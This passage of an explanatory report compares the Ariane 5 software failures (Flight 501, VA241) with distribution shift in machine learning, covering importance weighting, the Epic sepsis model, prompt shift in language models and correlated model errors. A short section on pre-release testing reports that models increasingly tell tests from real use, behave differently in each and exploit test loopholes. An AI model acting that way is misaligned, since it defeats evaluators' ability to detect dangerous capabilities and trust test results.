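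Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so the engineer would give limits of −1.25 and 1.25. After 40 seconds, v lies in [−50, 50] and the scaled value in [−50,000, 50,000]. This exceeds the integer's range, so the analyser flags the line.

| Input the engineer supplies | Velocity after 40 seconds (m/s) | Scaled value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 4, up to ±0.25 m/s² | −10 to 10 | −10,000 to 10,000 | Proved safe |
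| Ariane 5, up to ±1.25 m/s² | −50 to 50 | −50,000 to 50,000 | Alarm |
| No trajectory, sensor's full range of ±100 m/s² | −4,000 to 4,000 | −4,000,000 to 4,000,000 | Alarm |
| Ariane 5, alignment stopped at lift-off | 0 | 0 | Proved safe |

The first three rows use the same program. The analyser proves that the program is safe for the stated inputs, and an engineer has to decide whether those inputs match the ones it will receive on the rocket.

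### False alarms

An analyser can raise an alarm even when the program cannot fail. Suppose the horizontal acceleration of a third rocket rises evenly from 0 to 1.25 metres per second squared over the 40 seconds. Its velocity then reaches 25 metres per second, which fits. But an analyser given only the limits 0 and 1.25 must allow for the highest acceleration throughout, so it calculates a maximum of 50 metres per second and raises a false alarm.

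The engineer can remove the alarm by giving more detail. With a separate limit for each 10-second period, the highest possible velocity is:

10 × (0.3125 + 0.625 + 0.9375 + 1.25) = 31.25 metres per second

This fits, so the analyser can now prove the conversion safe. However, the engineer has more work to do and must get four limits right instead of one.

No tool can avoid this problem for every program. Monniaux's *Analyse statique* lists four properties that no analysis method can combine: working without human help, never giving a wrong result, proving everything that is true, and applying to runs and memory of unlimited size. Real computers have limited memory, so an analyser could in theory check every possible state, but n bits of memory have 2ⁿ states, and 300 bits already have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Tools like IABC lack the third property. They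 do not miss errors of the kind they check for, provided the stated assumptions hold, but they also flag some correct code.

Every alarm takes time to examine, so on a program of a few hundred thousand lines even a 5% false alarm rate can mean several person-years of work. Bouissou and colleagues, who included engineers from ESA and from Astrium, the company then responsible for building Ariane 5, called this a serious practical limit. Astrium still used the PolySpace tool on all its critical software in 2009, but had turned off the check for floating-point overflows to reduce false alarms. Because of false alarms, it had also given up a plan to use the tool on the safety software of the ATV, a cargo spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station.

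The disabled check would not have covered the error on Flight 501, because BH fitted easily into its 64-bit floating-point format and overflowed only when it was converted to an integer. But a tool that gives very wide ranges for floating-point values will also raise many false alarms where the program converts those values to integers.

### Results on space software

Bouissou and colleagues wrote that the first tool "provided some good help" on Ariane 5. They did not say how much code it covered, how many errors it found or how many of its alarms were false, so its part in the repair is hard to measure. But they published figures for newer tools, which they tested on a C research version of the ATV's safety software.

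One of these tools, Astrée, analysed about 8,000 lines of control code in two and a half minutes on a laptop, and 6,000 lines of navigation code in 1 minute 40 seconds. It found incorrect accesses to an array, incorrect uses of memory copying, and faulty numerical protections. By the end of the work it raised no false alarms. This was not the code that flew, and the developers had not written it to Astrium's usual standard, so the errors are weak evidence about the quality of flight software. The low number of alarms is more informative, although developers of Astrée helped write the paper. Astrée had also raised no false alarms on flight control software for the Airbus A340 and A380, but it could not analyse Ada, the language of the Ariane inertial unit.

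Astrée reached zero alarms on the ATV code partly because engineers added protections and "known facts", which are statements the tool assumes are correct. The engineers got these from their own analysis or from Fluctuat, the other tool in the study. They also had to define the acceptable input values, which Bouissou and colleagues said every project has to do for itself.

Fluctuat's analysis of a filter in the same software shows how much depends on that step. For inputs between −10 and 10, the tool followed every pass of the filter's loop and calculated an output between about −14.08 and 14.08, which agreed with the range in Astrium's documents. A later version calculated a single bound for the whole loop and produced a slightly wider range of −15.97 to 15.97. In a format with a maximum of 15, the filter's output would fit, but the wider bound would cause a false alarm. If the real input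 reached 20, the output could reach about 28, and neither analysis would have detected this because both assumed inputs between −10 and 10.

The study also reported that the ATV's navigation algorithm had been numerically unstable, so small rounding errors could grow. Engineers had validated it on a computer with a different precision from the spacecraft's, and did not see the problem until the last stage of ordinary testing, on the target computer.

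### Whether range analysis would have saved Flight 501

Monniaux says that Gilles Kahn, the Board member from INRIA, wanted the Board's report to attribute the accident to a lack of research, but the report did not include this. Monniaux thought that if effective automatic analysis had existed, the project might have used it and avoided the accident.

The result would have depended on which range the engineers supplied. The analyser would have flagged BH if given Ariane 5's trajectory. If given Ariane 4's, it would have proved the conversion safe, and the project would have had a mathematical proof for a wrong conclusion. Without any trajectory, it would probably have raised an alarm, but the engineers would have learned little from it, because they had already identified BH as a risk and judged it safe.

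In a tool like Astrée, the engineers would have entered that judgement as a known fact, and the alarm would have disappeared. They would at least have had to write down a number, such as a maximum horizontal velocity, which someone could later have compared with the new rocket's. A precondition in the code would also have recorded the limit, but the analyser checks that it is low enough to prevent an overflow.

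Monniaux asked what an analysis is worth if people use the system in conditions outside the analysis's assumptions. He answered that technical tools cannot fix an organisation that ignores their results, but are still worth improving. On Flight 501, the range check in R5 would also have needed the trajectory data in R10, because a range check is only as reliable as the trajectory data it uses.

Automatic analysis did help with another weakness, the division of knowledge between companies. According to MathWorks' *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability*, EADS, the aerospace group that Aerospatiale became part of in 2000, used PolySpace to check all its Ada software, including subcontractors' code. This is a customer story, and MathWorks has an interest in it because it sells the tool. Still, a prime contractor that analyzes a supplier's code itself can include trajectory data in the analysis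 that the supplier does not have.

### Ariane 5's record to 2023

Ariane 5 flew again on 30 October 1997, as Flight 502. The inertial units kept working, but the main engine's exhaust made the rocket roll more than engineers had expected. The engine shut down early and the payload reached a lower orbit than planned, so the flight counts as a partial failure. Flight 503, on 21 October 1998, was a full success.

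By its retirement in July 2023, Ariane 5 had made 117 launches, with two failures and three partial failures. The failure after Flight 501 was in December 2002, when the engine nozzle failed on the first flight of a more powerful version. A faulty upper stage caused a partial failure in July 2001. The last partial failure, Flight VA241 in January 2018, was the 97th launch and ended a run of 82 successes, so the other four failures and partial failures all happened in the first 14 launches.

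If only the two total failures count, Ariane 5 succeeded in 115 of 117 launches, or 98.3%, close to the planners' goal of 98.5%. If the partial failures also count, the figure is 95.7%. The inertial units did not cause another total loss, but it is unclear from the record how much any one of the Board's recommendations contributed to this reliability, because engineers changed many other parts of the rocket over those 27 years.

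### Flight VA241: a valid number for the wrong mission

On 25 January 2018, an Ariane 5 took off from Kourou with two communications satellites, SES-14 and Al Yah 3, and flew in the wrong direction from the start. Ground stations lost its telemetry after about nine and a half minutes because it was off course. Both satellites separated in working order, but their orbit was tilted almost 21 degrees from the equator instead of the planned 3.

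Four weeks later, an independent commission chaired by ESA's inspector general announced that the cause was the azimuth value used to align the inertial units. Azimuth is a compass direction measured in degrees from north, so 90 degrees is due east. Engineers had left the value at 90 degrees, the standard for Ariane 5 flights to geostationary transfer orbit. This mission needed 70 degrees because its transfer orbit was unusual, with a highest point of about 45,000 kilometres.

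An inertial unit can find north for itself, but the flight program presumably steers relative to a chosen reference direction, and both have to use the same one. A 20-degree disagreement would turn the whole flight path by 20 degrees. The orbit supports this explanation. If a rocket leaves a site at latitude L on a heading that is an angle θ from due east, the tilt of its orbit, i, is roughly given by:

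cos i = cos L × cos θ

Kourou is about five degrees from the equator. A heading 20 degrees south of east gives cos i ≈ 0.996 × 0.940 ≈ 0.936, so i is about 21 degrees. The planned 3 degrees plus the reported error of almost 18 gives nearly the same figure. (The formula ignores the Earth's rotation and any steering later in the flight.)

The commission found that the standard checks had missed the wrong azimuth. French newspapers reported that the launch team had stopped double-checking the guidance parameters to avoid duplicated work, but Arianespace and the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, said that the control processes had not changed. The error was probably easy to overlook because 90 degrees had been correct on most earlier flights, so a reviewer who compared the mission data with those of a previous launch would have seen the same value.

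As on Flight 501, the project had reused something that was right for earlier flights without adapting it to a different mission. The backup could not help on VA241 either, because both inertial units had the same wrong azimuth. But this time the software contained no fault, and an interval analysis would have accepted 90 degrees, which is an ordinary azimuth. The satellites survived because no exception stopped the units, which kept sending consistent data, though in the wrong frame of reference. SES-14 was expected to reach its final orbit about four weeks late, and Al Yah 3 used so much extra propellant that its expected working life fell to about nine years.

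The error also put people on the ground at some risk because the rocket passed close to the town of Kourou. Industry officials later said that letting it continue had seemed less dangerous than destroying it and dropping debris on the area.

The Board's recommendation R2, a complete simulation with realistic inputs before any mission, might have caught the wrong azimuth, but only if engineers had separately calculated the simulated rocket's starting direction from the target orbit. If they had copied it from the mission data used by the inertial units, the simulation and the units would both have used 90 degrees, and the simulated flight would have gone as planned.

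## Distribution shift: when a trained model meets data it was not tested on

An engineer with the Ariane code and the rocket's trajectory could have calculated where the software would fail. This is rarely possible with a machine learning model, because nobody writes its rules. A computer adjusts the model until its answers fit examples that developers have collected, so those examples are the main evidence of where the model works.

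### What a test score promises

Suppose developers use the records of past patients to train a model that estimates whether a patient has a certain disease. Each record has an input, x, such as the patient's age, temperature and blood results, and an outcome, y, whether the patient had the disease. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce its errors on these records. The model can do this partly by fitting the quirks of particular records, so the developers hold some records back from training and test the finished model on those.

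The argument for trusting the test score assumes that every record is a random draw from a single distribution, which specifies what cases can occur and how often. If the model is right on 9,325 of 10,000 test records, its accuracy is 93.25%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. That margin covers only chance variation in which records were drawn. The developers can expect about 93% accuracy on future patients if those patients come from the same distribution. The 5% bound from Ariane 4's flight record likewise depended on future flights coming from the same distribution as past ones.

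### Three ways the data can change

*Distribution shift* means that this condition does not hold. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) defines it as a difference between the joint density of the training data and that of the data the model meets later. The joint density, p(x, y), describes how often each input and outcome occur together. It can be split in two ways:

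p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the chance of the outcome for a patient with a given input, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome. Each common kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. A hospital might start to admit older patients, for example, but a patient of a given age with given blood results has the same risk as before.

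In class-prior shift, also called target shift, outcomes become more or less common, but patients with a given outcome look the same as before. This can change how often a model's warnings are right, even if the model works as well as before on both sick and healthy patients. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. If 100 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the model flags 80 of them and 90 healthy patients, so 47% of its warnings are right. If only 20 have the disease, it flags 16 of them and 98 healthy patients, so only 14% are right.

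In class-posterior shift, often called concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input now implies a different outcome. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives the example of doctors who change how often they order a laboratory test for sick and for healthy patients. If a model has learned that an ordered test is a sign of disease, that sign becomes stronger or weaker even though the disease is the same.

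A fourth possibility is a change in p(x | y), where patients with the same outcome look different from before. Real shifts often combine several of these changes.

### Reweighting the test error

If developers know how the inputs have changed, they can sometimes work out the new error rate from the old test. They give each test case a weight, w, equal to its density in use divided by its density in the training data:

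w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

The expected error in use is then the average of w(x) × error(x) over the test data. This works because p_train(x) × w(x) = p_use(x), so a case twice as common in use as in the test counts twice. Statisticians call this method importance weighting. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) calls it "principled and widely adopted" and cites Shimodaira (2000).

As an example, take a model that is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If rare cases are 5% of the test data, its score is:

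0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9325

If rare cases make up half of the cases in use, the accuracy is:

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.775

| | Common cases | Rare cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each kind | 95% | 60% | |
| Share of the test data | 95% | 5% | 93.25% |
| Share in use | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Weight | 0.53 | 10 | |

The model is the same in both rows, but its error rate more than triples, from 6.75% to 22.5%. Applying the weights to the test results gives the 77.5% accuracy without any new data.

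The reweighted figure is less certain than the original. Only 500 of the 10,000 test records are rare cases, but the model's accuracy on them now determines half of the result, so the margin of error grows from about half a percentage point to more than two. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift* also warns that the estimate can have high variance when the ratios are large.

Developers usually have to estimate the weights too. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) does this by training a second model to tell training cases from cases in use. Inputs that this model rates as much more likely to come from use get large weights. According to *Mandoline* (2021), this is difficult for complex data with many variables. Developers can also apply the weights during training, so that the model learns more from the examples most like those in use. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*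 (Kimura and Hino, 2024) reviews many such applications.

Weights that depend only on the inputs correct for covariate shift, and weights that depend only on the outcome correct for class-prior shift. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, the developers need outcomes from actual use to calculate the weights, and with enough of those they could measure the error directly.

### Where the training density is zero

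The formula fails for any input that occurs in use but never in the training data, because computing w would require dividing by zero. *Generalizing Importance Weighting* defines the support of a distribution as the set of cases with a density above zero. Reweighting works only if the support of the training data includes everything the model will meet.

Suppose 10% of cases in use are of a kind that never occurs in the test data, and the other 90% are distributed as before. The reweighted test results cover only the 90%. If the model's accuracy on the new cases is a, its overall accuracy is:

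0.9 × 0.9325 + 0.1 × a

Overall accuracy is 83.9% if the model is always wrong on the new cases and 93.9% if it is always right. Test data from the same source cannot narrow this range, however much of it there is. Flight 501 was a new case in this sense, because its flight conditions were outside those of the Ariane 4 flights.

A test set can also miss a kind of case that occurs in the distribution it was sampled from. If a condition affects 1 patient in 20,000, there is about a 61% chance that a random sample of 10,000 includes nobody with it. The test density for these patients is above zero, but the developers then have no results from them to reweight.

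### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released a model to warn hospital staff which patients were at risk. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record and converts the sum into a risk score. It updated the score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

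Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested this first version in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using records of 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis by US public health surveillance criteria, or by diagnosis codes together with clinical signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By this definition, patients had sepsis in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

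The AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's figures. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis (67% of the sepsis cases). About 12% of the flagged patients, 843 in all, had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Of those 843, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, so for most patients with sepsis the alerts added little to what clinicians were already doing.

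### Why Epic's figures and Michigan's differed

The two evaluations defined sepsis differently, so the change in population may not fully explain the gap between their results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that clinicians miss sepsis and that billing practices differ between hospitals. The Michigan team also left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

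This was a change in p(y | x), because the same patient record could count as sepsis under one definition and not under the other, even if the patients had not changed. The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor's antibiotic order both raises the score and marks the onset of sepsis, part of the model's apparent performance comes from detecting what the doctor already suspects.

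Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite other results for the first version that fit this explanation. One study that used diagnosis codes found an AUC of 0.83. Another found 0.62. When its researchers counted only scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. These studies covered different hospitals, so the sepsis definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

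Other evidence points to differences between patients. Researchers compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

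COVID-19 changed hospitals' patient populations within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the sepsis model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

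Part of this increase came from cancelled surgery, which left a higher proportion of seriously ill patients, but this cannot explain all of it. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the same 953 daily alerts would have covered 14% of those remaining. Instead, daily alerts rose to 1,363, so the hospitals must have had more patients with high scores than before, many of whom probably had COVID-19.

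The sharp change in the distribution of scores is good evidence that the inputs shifted. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether these alerts were accurate, so their data do not show how many more mistakes the model made. They raised dataset shift only as a possible cause of the extra alerts.

### The second version, trained on local patients

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The second version came out in 2022, in August according to Becker's and in November according to Dutta and colleagues. The difference may reflect a gradual release.

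Epic made several changes at once. The new version used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ dysfunction and suspected infection. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals could also train the model on their own past patients before using it.

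Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Each system had first trained it on its own data. The old version ran silently in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one, which was better at every site and on every measure. Epic's figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results were in line with the developer's.

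The sites still differed from one another:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could get very different results. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. False alarms were also still common, and staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

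The differences in AUC cannot come only from how common sepsis was, because the AUC compares a patient with sepsis to one without, regardless of how many there are of each. The patients must also have differed in ways that affected the model's scores. The two sites with the lowest AUCs were specialist referral centres, where many patients without sepsis are also very ill. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

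Mass General Brigham trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. Dutta and colleagues then recorded its scores for 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 against the definition the model was trained on, 0.94 against the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 against the public health surveillance definition. The scores and patients were the same in all three comparisons, so the differences come entirely from the definition of sepsis.

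The researchers also checked whether the model was merely picking up on doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. Excluding scores recorded after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little difference, but excluding those recorded after the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUC to 0.75. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, about 11% of flagged patients had sepsis.

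The second version is clearly better, but the evidence does not show how much of the improvement came from local training, because Epic changed the definition, the algorithm and the training data together. Wong and colleagues said they could not judge how the new model would perform without local training. Mass General Brigham trained on fewer encounters than Epic had used for the first version, which suggests that the source of the data can matter more than the amount. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

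### Language models and unfamiliar users

A model can do badly at a hospital because it learned from different patients or because that hospital's patients are harder to assess, and the sepsis results mix these two effects. Researchers can separate them by comparing two models on the same new cases, one trained on similar cases and one on different ones. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this for language models in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*.

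The researchers used WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people had typed into OpenAI's models in exchange for free access. They sorted the English prompts by date, by location and by type of user (how early people had started and how often they wrote). They then trained three small open models (two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3) to imitate the recorded answers for one group of prompts, and tested them on another. For each test, they also trained a comparison model from the same starting model, using the same amount of data from the group being tested. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which of the two gave the better answer.

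Across 192 combinations of training and test groups, the models trained on other prompts lost 73% of comparisons on average. When the groups were different types of user, they lost 88%. The effect of time seems to have been smaller in some cases. For example, a model trained on the first few months lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from month 7, tied 15% and won about a third. Performance worsened as the gap in time grew.

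The 73% is the share of comparisons in which the other model's answer was better, not a fall in accuracy. If the change of users had made no difference, the two models would have won about equally often, so the effect is real. Its practical size is unclear because the figure doesn't measure how much better the answers were.

Another limitation of the study is that WildChat's answers came from several OpenAI models, and different users may have had answers from different ones. The comparison model may therefore have done better partly because it had learned the style of the answers that group received. In that case, the relation between prompt and answer would have changed as well as the prompts. The study's models were also small by 2026 standards, so the result is better evidence about specialised models with a narrow group of users than about the largest general ones.

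### Larger and more varied training data

If rare cases cause most of the errors, an obvious remedy is to add more of them to the training data. Suppose this raises rare-case accuracy in the earlier example from 60% to 80%. When rare cases are half of the test cases, overall accuracy rises from 77.5% to 87.5%. On the original test, where they are 5%, it rises only from 93.25% to 94.25%. A developer who looks only at the original test could easily conclude that the extra data was hardly worth collecting.

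Large language models first learn from very large and varied collections of text, a stage called pretraining, before developers train them for particular tasks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), citing research from 2020, says that large-scale pretraining has generally made models more robust to unfamiliar data than earlier ones. It also says they remain vulnerable to many shifts in actual use, including difficult ones such as very long inputs and conversations with many turns. This is a summary of other research, not a new measurement.

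Seegmiller and Preum's results fit both halves of that statement. All three of their base models were pretrained, yet the choice of prompts in the later stage still made a large difference. Their study did not include models without pretraining, so it cannot show how much worse the losses would have been. Broad data reduce the problem because they cover more of the cases that arise in use and make others less rare, but developers can include only the variety they can find or foresee.

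### Tests before release

It is especially hard to predict what data a general-purpose AI system will meet in use, because people can ask it to do almost anything. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and other evaluations when they decide on releases. They found that these tests miss risks from use in new domains and on new tasks, since "test conditions differ from real-world usage to varying degrees".

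They also reported that testing before release had become harder because models were more often distinguishing tests from real use, behaving differently in the two, and exploiting loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release.

Distribution shift is particularly difficult to correct when every test contains some sign that it is a test and no real case does. In ordinary covariate shift, the test and real cases overlap, and reweighting can correct for the difference. Here the two sets of inputs do not overlap, so no weighting of the test results will show how the model behaves without the sign. More test cases of the same kind would only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely.

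Bengio and colleagues list field-testing, which means evaluating a system in the setting where people will use it, as a complement to these evaluations. Mass General Brigham's silent trial was a field test, because the model scored real patients while clinicians worked as usual. A silent trial is harder to arrange for an AI agent that takes actions, since each action affects what the agent meets next. The trial could record the agent's first choice in a real situation, but not what would have followed.

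## How far Flight 501 resembles a model used under distribution shift

In machine learning terms, the Ariane 4 launches were test data for the inertial unit's software, and Flight 501 gave it input from a different distribution. The input was the rocket's horizontal motion while the alignment function was running, and an error was an overflow of the horizontal bias (BH). The error rate was 0 over the Ariane 4 flights and 1 on Ariane 5, because Ariane 5's planned trajectory took BH past its limit on every normal flight.

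Nick Tudor (2020), a colleague of the Inquiry Board's only British member, agreed in a mailing-list message that the software had a failure rate of 1, or 0 if it never met such inputs. He concluded that the loss was a system problem and that "reliability" was the wrong word for it.

Flight 501 was a case of covariate shift, since an Ariane 4 that gained horizontal speed as fast would also have lost both inertial reference units. Reweighting the Ariane 4 flight record could not have predicted the failure, because no flight in it had such a large horizontal bias (BH).

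However, the software did not fail as soon as it left the tested range. By the rough estimate given earlier, BH on Ariane 4 never rose above about a quarter to a half of its limit. On Ariane 5 it passed that level and kept rising for several seconds while both units worked normally. Unfamiliar conditions make a failure possible, and how soon it happens depends on where the real limit lies.

Others have come close to this comparison. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) describes Flight 501 as a clash between an assumption about the physical environment and the actual environment. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a blog post about a Nancy Leveson paper that covers Flight 501 and four other accidents, refers to the previous day's post on AI safety and asks what the accidents might teach the designers of self-driving cars. The point-by-point comparison below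 is original to this report.

### An assumption nobody could check, and a record that did not transfer

*Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* states the hidden assumption as "horizontal velocity can be represented by a short integer", meaning a 16-bit one. (Strictly, the number was BH, which is related to horizontal velocity.) The corresponding assumption for a trained model is that new cases come from the same distribution as its training data. Machine learning engineers know this assumption well, but it is hard to turn into something a customer can check. A hospital could easily confirm that its patients were adults, but it would need access to the records of the 405,000 encounters behind the first Epic sepsis model to confirm that its patients resembled those.

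*Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) is one attempt to write such assumptions down, for the libraries that programmers use to build neural networks. A library's developers write contracts stating what a model and its function calls must satisfy, and the system checks them as the program runs. Without such checks, a programmer who breaks an unstated rule can end up with a model that is "silently wrong".

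Jézéquel and Meyer called reuse without a contract "sheer folly", and they could write the contract for the BH conversion in one line. A contract for a trained model can specify the format and permitted ranges of its inputs, but not where its answers stop being accurate, because the developers usually don't know.

Both systems also had a good record under other conditions. More Ariane 4 flights would have added no evidence about Ariane 5, and more encounters from the hospitals Epic had used might have added little about Michigan. But the effect was much larger for Flight 501. The inertial units went from never failing to always failing, while the sepsis model did worse at Michigan than in Epic's own tests but still better than guessing. Flight 501 is an extreme case because the values of BH in the last seconds before the overflow did not overlap with those from Ariane 4.

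The Ariane 4 flights only tested the inertial unit's software, but developers use past data both to train a model and to test it. A gap in the data can therefore make the model worse and also keep them from noticing the problem.

### Copies that fail together

Two copies of the same trained model share the same flaws, as Ariane 5's two inertial units did. If a hospital ran the sepsis model on two computers, the second would protect against a broken machine but would give each patient the same score as the first. Two runs of a language model can differ because it usually chooses its words partly at random, but both draw on the same training.

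A system designer might try to avoid this by using models from different companies, as an engineer might have commissioned a second program for the backup inertial unit. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how different such models are, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

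| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures differ because Helm questions have three wrong options, while most HuggingFace questions have nine. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

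Some of this agreement had obvious sources. On HuggingFace, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than others, and models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more. Even after controlling for these factors, two models on Helm that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than an average pair. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between one Google model and one from the company Writer, but the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so pairing them would have added almost no diversity.

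The measure records which wrong answer the models chose, but does not show how often they were wrong at the same time, which is what β represents in the common-cause calculation. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would probably also agree more often than chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting among 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models had each been right 80% of the time and made errors independently, a majority would have been right on more than 99%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models did differ,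 but the vote could not always pick out the correct answer. Voting worked better for the student programs in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, where groups of three failed far less often than single programs.

Shared errors also make one model less reliable as a check on another. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company.

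In one simulation, 20 employers used language models to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If they had ranked applicants at random, the probability that all 20 would reject a given applicant would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of those applicants were probably poor candidates, so this is not an error rate. In another simulation, employers hired the best people when they all used the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike, so diversity is worth having only if it doesn't reduce accuracy too much.

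These results only partly support the comparison with Flight 501. Both studies used standard test questions, so neither measured whether models fail together on unfamiliar inputs. They may well, since companies train them on much of the same public text, which probably leaves many of the same gaps. But unlike the two inertial units, different models do not share every fault. Most of the models in Kim and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend with accuracy suggests newer ones could be more alike.

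### One limit, a known trajectory and an alarm

The Ariane fault involved one number with an exact limit, which an engineer could compare with the trajectory. A model that takes in 100 measurements has no line of code that sets such a limit, and its errors may depend on combinations of measurements that individually look ordinary.

Simple range checks also become less useful as the number of measurements grows. Suppose that an engineer defines the usual range of each measurement so that 99% of past cases fall within it. If the 100 measurements are independent, the share of ordinary cases that fall within every range is:

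0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The check would flag the other 63% as unusual although nothing had changed. Real measurements are not independent, so the true share would be lower, but the check would still raise false alarms.

The second difference is how much the people involved knew in advance. The project had the Ariane 5 trajectory years before the launch and had used it in simulations. COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks, and the developers of a public chatbot cannot list what people will ask it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives examples between these extremes, such as rain or fog heavier than the maximum the designers allowed for, or a self-driving car that has to take a tunnel under a river because its planned bridge is closed. A designer could foresee either of these, but not every event of that kind.

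This difference is one of degree. A hospital that buys a sepsis model has records of its past patients, much as the Ariane 5 project knew its rocket's trajectory, and the second version of Epic's sepsis model uses those records for local training. If a developer moves a model to a known new setting without testing it there, the comparison with Flight 501 is very close.

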